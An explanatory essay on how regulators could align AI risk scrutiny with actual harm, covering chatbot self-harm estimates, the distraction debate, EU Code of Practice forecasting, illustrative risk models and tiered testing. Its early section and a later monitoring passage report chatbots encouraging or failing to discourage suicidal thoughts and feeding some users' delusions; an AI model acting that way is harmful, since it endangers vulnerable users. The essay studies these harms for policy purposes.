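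### How large is the harm from chatbots?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by the end of that year, so these shares would be roughly 1.3 million and 600,000 people. The figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not how many it harms.

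Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the harm more directly by estimating how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with Americans. They put the number at 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations on the subject rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which chatbots responded this way fell from 60 to 33 percent even as the total grew.

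The incident databases contain almost none of this. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's records, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The gap between bad replies and recorded cases is very large, but the two aren't directly comparable, since most bad replies don't lead to an injury.

The estimate of 4 million is also probably too high, because it relies on the failure rates that OpenAI published for deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that these don't represent ordinary use. The downward trend is more reliable than the totals, but Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59 percent probability that chatbots became safer while use grew.

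Nobody knows whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent, because they also persuade some people to get help. About 720,000 people a year die by suicide, according to the World Health Organization. If chatbots raised or lowered that number by 0.1 percent, the difference would be about 700 deaths a year, which is close to the 1,000 expected deaths in the disaster example but too small to stand out in mortality statistics. A harm that is already happening can therefore be almost as hard to quantify as one that hasn't happened yet.

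### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics go beyond calling the lists incomplete and say that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

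In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

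The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found no such effect, so the lower rating may have been due to chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least immediately after someone reads a few headlines.

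*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* stretches the finding by treating it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiments can't show how governments allocate resources. People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about fraud, but an institute that moves ten of its 100 testers to biology has ten fewer for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention remain open questions.

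Critics would also have to show that talk of extinction caused any shift in resources. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the investment boom that critics blame on such talk: ChatGPT increased interest in AI, which led to both more investment and more fear. Public opinion may even push politicians towards addressing present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI, while campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

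Britain's AI Security Institute shows how hard it would be to measure a trade-off between work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms. Its change of remit in 2025 dropped bias, as critics of catastrophic lists might have feared, but added criminal misuse such as fraud, which is also a present harm. A fair comparison would also require knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. If ministers founded the institute in 2023 mainly because they feared a catastrophe, that fear is partly why research on fraud has since received funding.

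## What would make scrutiny follow harm more closely?

A regulator that wanted to test the most harmful capabilities first would need estimates of harms that haven't happened yet. European rules already oblige companies to make some. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company must divide each of four mandatory risks into measurable tiers of capability, then estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions.

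### Pooling the companies' forecasts

Companies can also forecast together. The Code's signatories meet the EU AI Office in a taskforce, and at the third meeting they considered combining their estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Neither the AI Office nor the companies appear to have published a pooled forecast since. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no forecasting scheme. That meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the monitoring of released models, copyright, and when a company may advance its models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one.

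The idea is still promising, because officials could check such forecasts fairly soon. If a company predicts that it will reach its next cyber tier by December, the AI Office can find out in January whether it did. The forecasts could also help test designers decide what to work on. For example, tests of manipulation are at an early stage, and designers would have a reason to improve them now if several companies expected to reach a higher manipulation tier within a year.

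An average could hide the most important forecast, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies put their chances of reaching the next cyber tier within a year at 5, 5, 10, 10 and 70 percent. The average is 20 percent. But the danger begins when the first company gets there, and if the five are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95² × 0.9² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

Even if the companies' progress is closely linked, the chance is at least 70 percent. The AI Office would therefore need the individual forecasts, which companies may prefer to keep private because they reveal product plans.

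Pooling also assumes that the companies are predicting the same thing. Each defines its own tiers, so one company's next tier may be far more dangerous than another's. OpenAI's governance framework has no tiers for manipulation, so the company may have nothing to contribute on that risk.

### Whose forecasts are worth having?

AI company leaders' public predictions have been fairly accurate, even though companies have reasons to distort their forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated it even more.

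That record may not carry over to forecasts made for a regulator. A chief executive gains from predicting rapid progress to investors, but might prefer to tell the AI Office that the next danger threshold is far away, since saying it is near could lead the office to ask questions. If the AI Office published old forecasts beside what happened, outsiders could at least see which companies repeatedly erred in their own favour.

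Independent forecasts are becoming cheap. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, while AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models do their own research every week and estimate how likely various catastrophes are.

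According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), these models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), human experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade.

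Nobody can settle a disagreement about extinction by waiting to see whether it happens. Harford points out that AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people can observe and which might reveal something about larger ones. The link may be weak, though, because a billion-pound fraud and an engineered pandemic have little in common.

Officials choosing what to scrutinise also need to make a harder kind of forecast, about how much a risk would fall if they tested for a capability and required safeguards. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and the experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to think the systems still trail the best humans.

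Some critics would keep estimates of extinction risk from AI out of policy. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated method exists for making these estimates, so they make guesses look rigorous. Governments also have to justify restrictions to the public, and they can't do that with a number nobody can explain. This is a strong argument against ranking AI risks by their estimated chance of ending humanity, but a much weaker one against forecasts of when a company will reach a defined threshold, since events will soon prove those right or wrong. Normal Tech's writers value forecasting in general, and one of them advises a forecasting panel.

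### Following one attack step by step

Risk modelling can show evaluators what to test, which a single probability of disaster doesn't do. Modellers divide the route from a capability to a harm into steps and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have established methods for this. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, mention attempts to adapt these methods to frontier AI, but find that such applications are still comparatively limited.

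Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that criminals use an AI model in 100 attempts a year to shut down a hospital:

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Shutdowns a year across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets into the office network | 50% | 40–60% | 0.32–0.48 |
| It gets from there to the medical systems | 10% | 1–50% | 0.04–2.0 |
| Staff fail to notice in time | 40% | 30–50% | 0.3–0.5 |
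| The backups fail | 20% | 15–25% | 0.3–0.5 |

Using the best guesses, the expected number of shutdowns is:

100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4 a year

Suppose officials would require new safeguards if they expected more than one shutdown a year. Better information about the first, third or fourth step alone couldn't change their decision, because the expected total would stay at or below 0.5. Only the second step could raise the total above one, so that is the step to test. It could do so because its range is wide, not because its probability is low, since doubling any of the four probabilities would double the total.

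Yet benchmarks of hacking ability mostly measure something like the first step. Another set of questions about software flaws would add little here, but a test on a simulated network with realistic internal barriers could be very informative. Australia's cyber security centre noted that Mythos often got stuck at such barriers, so a successor that got past them would matter more than one that found twice as many flaws. The number of attempts is also uncertain, and more than 250 a year would take the total past one. Police or insurers might be able to supply that figure, which can't come from testing a model.

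American nuclear regulators learned the value and limits of this method in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that small leaks, equipment faults and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks that had dominated safety planning. Four years later, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the accident at Three Mile Island. But a review panel had concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The study was therefore more useful for identifying which failures to examine than for calculating the total risk.

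The Code requires companies to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity, but it allows an estimate such as "moderate". A company that gives only that rating can't work out which step to test, and outsiders have no numbers to dispute.

### Disasters with no precedent

A risk model covers only the routes to harm that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers this the main obstacle to modelling AI risk, because analysts can't assign a probability to an event they haven't imagined. Doctors testing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it, but the paper argues that many of the possible harms from frontier AI haven't been identified.

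One proposal is to divide the assessment of disasters that have never happened between two groups. The first writes detailed scenarios, including the causes and what might have limited the damage. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, then estimates how often each disaster would occur and what it would cost. To use invented numbers, an event expected once in 200 years, with an average loss of $20 billion, would have an expected loss of $100 million a year. Decision-makers combine the results, and the groups repeat the exercise.

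Carpenter and colleagues want the groups to stay independent. This makes sense, because people who spend weeks on a vivid story may come to find it likely. The underwriters can also reduce alarm if they find that a frightening scenario depends on several improbable coincidences.

The American government already asks insurers to do part of this. In 2024 its terrorism insurance programme had them estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the scenario specified the street corner and the wind direction. But the insurers didn't have to estimate the probability of the attack, and for AI, probability is harder to estimate than losses. The evidence that the full method works is a mathematical model, so the method still needs to be tried in practice.

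Scenarios can be useful even without probabilities. Stephen Casper and his co-authors at Harvard imagined a terrorist attack in which AI helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the model would probably be open-weight, or closed with poor safeguards, because a developer that uses all the available protections can make consistent misuse very difficult. If he is right, testers should spend less time on the most careful companies and more on other developers.

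### Cheap tests first, expensive tests later

Joaquin Vanschoren's two-stage proposal is about which models to test. Every general-purpose model would go through cheap tests, and only some would go on to expensive ones. A group of experts from several disciplines would decide what score or warning sign sends a model to the second stage. Vanschoren wrote as an outside expert, and the European Commission hasn't adopted the proposal as its position.

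Testing in two stages could save a lot of money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 200 models, that the first stage costs €10,000 per model and the second €1 million, and that 20 models reach the second stage. The total is €22 million, compared with €200 million for giving every model the second-stage tests. But the regulator saves this money by not looking closely at 180 models. If nine of those were dangerous, fully testing a random 30 of the 180 would have about an 80% chance of catching at least one, but would add €30 million to the €22 million already spent.

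A capability test would probably still be a better way to decide which models to scrutinise than training computation. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to five to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computation threshold within a few years, and suggested considering capabilities as well. Some of the most capable models are now trained with less computation than California's threshold.

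The proposal covers only general-purpose models, so specialised biological ones would still escape scrutiny. It also takes the list of risks as given, so a regulator could choose the right 20 models and still test them for the wrong risks.

### Looking for risks that aren't on the list

The Code requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through fixed questions. It also requires companies to gather information from outside the model, and suggests incident databases, expert panels and interviews with ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. These are examples, so a company can skip the interviews.

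Records of how people use a model may be more informative than a laboratory test. At the July taskforce meeting, the AI Office explained how companies could use these records to assess risks. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) describes this as a move from a snapshot to continuous observation. Such monitoring might have shown sooner that chatbots were encouraging some users' delusions. However, it reduces users' privacy and can't cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

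Outsiders with good access could search too. The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how evaluators could widen the scope of an assessment while it is under way. Without that option, if an evaluator hired to examine hacking finds something worse, the company could use the original contract to stop them from pursuing it.

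Somebody also has to watch the whole field. In July 2025 the Code's drafters complained that scanning the frontier of AI was nobody's job at the AI Office, whose staff were always meeting urgent deadlines, and called for a foresight unit. The office has since made some progress. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory body. A week later it invited the Act's scientific panel, which can alert the office to systemic risks, to suggest topics for the panel's own work (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

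An institute that searches widely could find more risks than it can test thoroughly. With 100 testers, it can assign 25 to each of four risks, but only about four to each of 24. To narrow the list, a few people could sketch how each new risk could lead to harm, and the institute could then run tests only where the result might change a decision.

### What would take a risk off the list?

Lists also need regular review, and their parts go out of date at different speeds. Vanschoren suggests updating benchmarks and thresholds every six months and retiring tests that no longer work. The Code requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner after a serious incident, and to explain any change. Its drafters wanted the Code itself reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases.

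Neither Vanschoren nor the drafters explain what evidence would justify removing a risk from a list. Without a rule, a list either grows forever or loses items whenever they become inconvenient. A lack of incidents is a poor reason to remove a risk, because it may mean that the scrutiny is working. Similarly, the EPA's experts ranked some pollution low because the agency already controlled it. Difficulty of measurement, one of the filters Maynard found in companies' own lists, is also a poor reason, because it isn't evidence of safety.

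Under a better rule, based on risk modelling, a regulator could take a risk off the list when good evidence shows that at least one step on every known route to harm has become very unlikely, and would stay so without the scrutiny. For example, if DNA suppliers everywhere had to screen their orders and tests showed that criminals couldn't get around the screening, a chatbot's advice on assembling a virus would matter less. The regulator could require the same result at two successive reviews before removing the risk, keep a cheap test running afterwards and publish its reasons.

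### What should the public decide?

A system run entirely by forecasters and risk modellers could miss harms that the public notices first, as families did with chatbots. The public also has a legitimate say in how bad a harm is, because forecasters have no special authority to decide how many sexual deepfakes are as bad as one death.

Officials could let public opinion influence how much weight they give a harm and which new risks they investigate, while relying on evidence to estimate how likely each harm is. In practice, judgements of weight and likelihood are hard to separate, since people who dread something also tend to think it likely. An institute could still assign, say, ten of its 100 testers to whatever worries people most, and publish what they find. If a widely feared capability turned out to be weak, the testers could move on, and the published results would give the public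 a better reason to stop worrying than an official's reassurance would.
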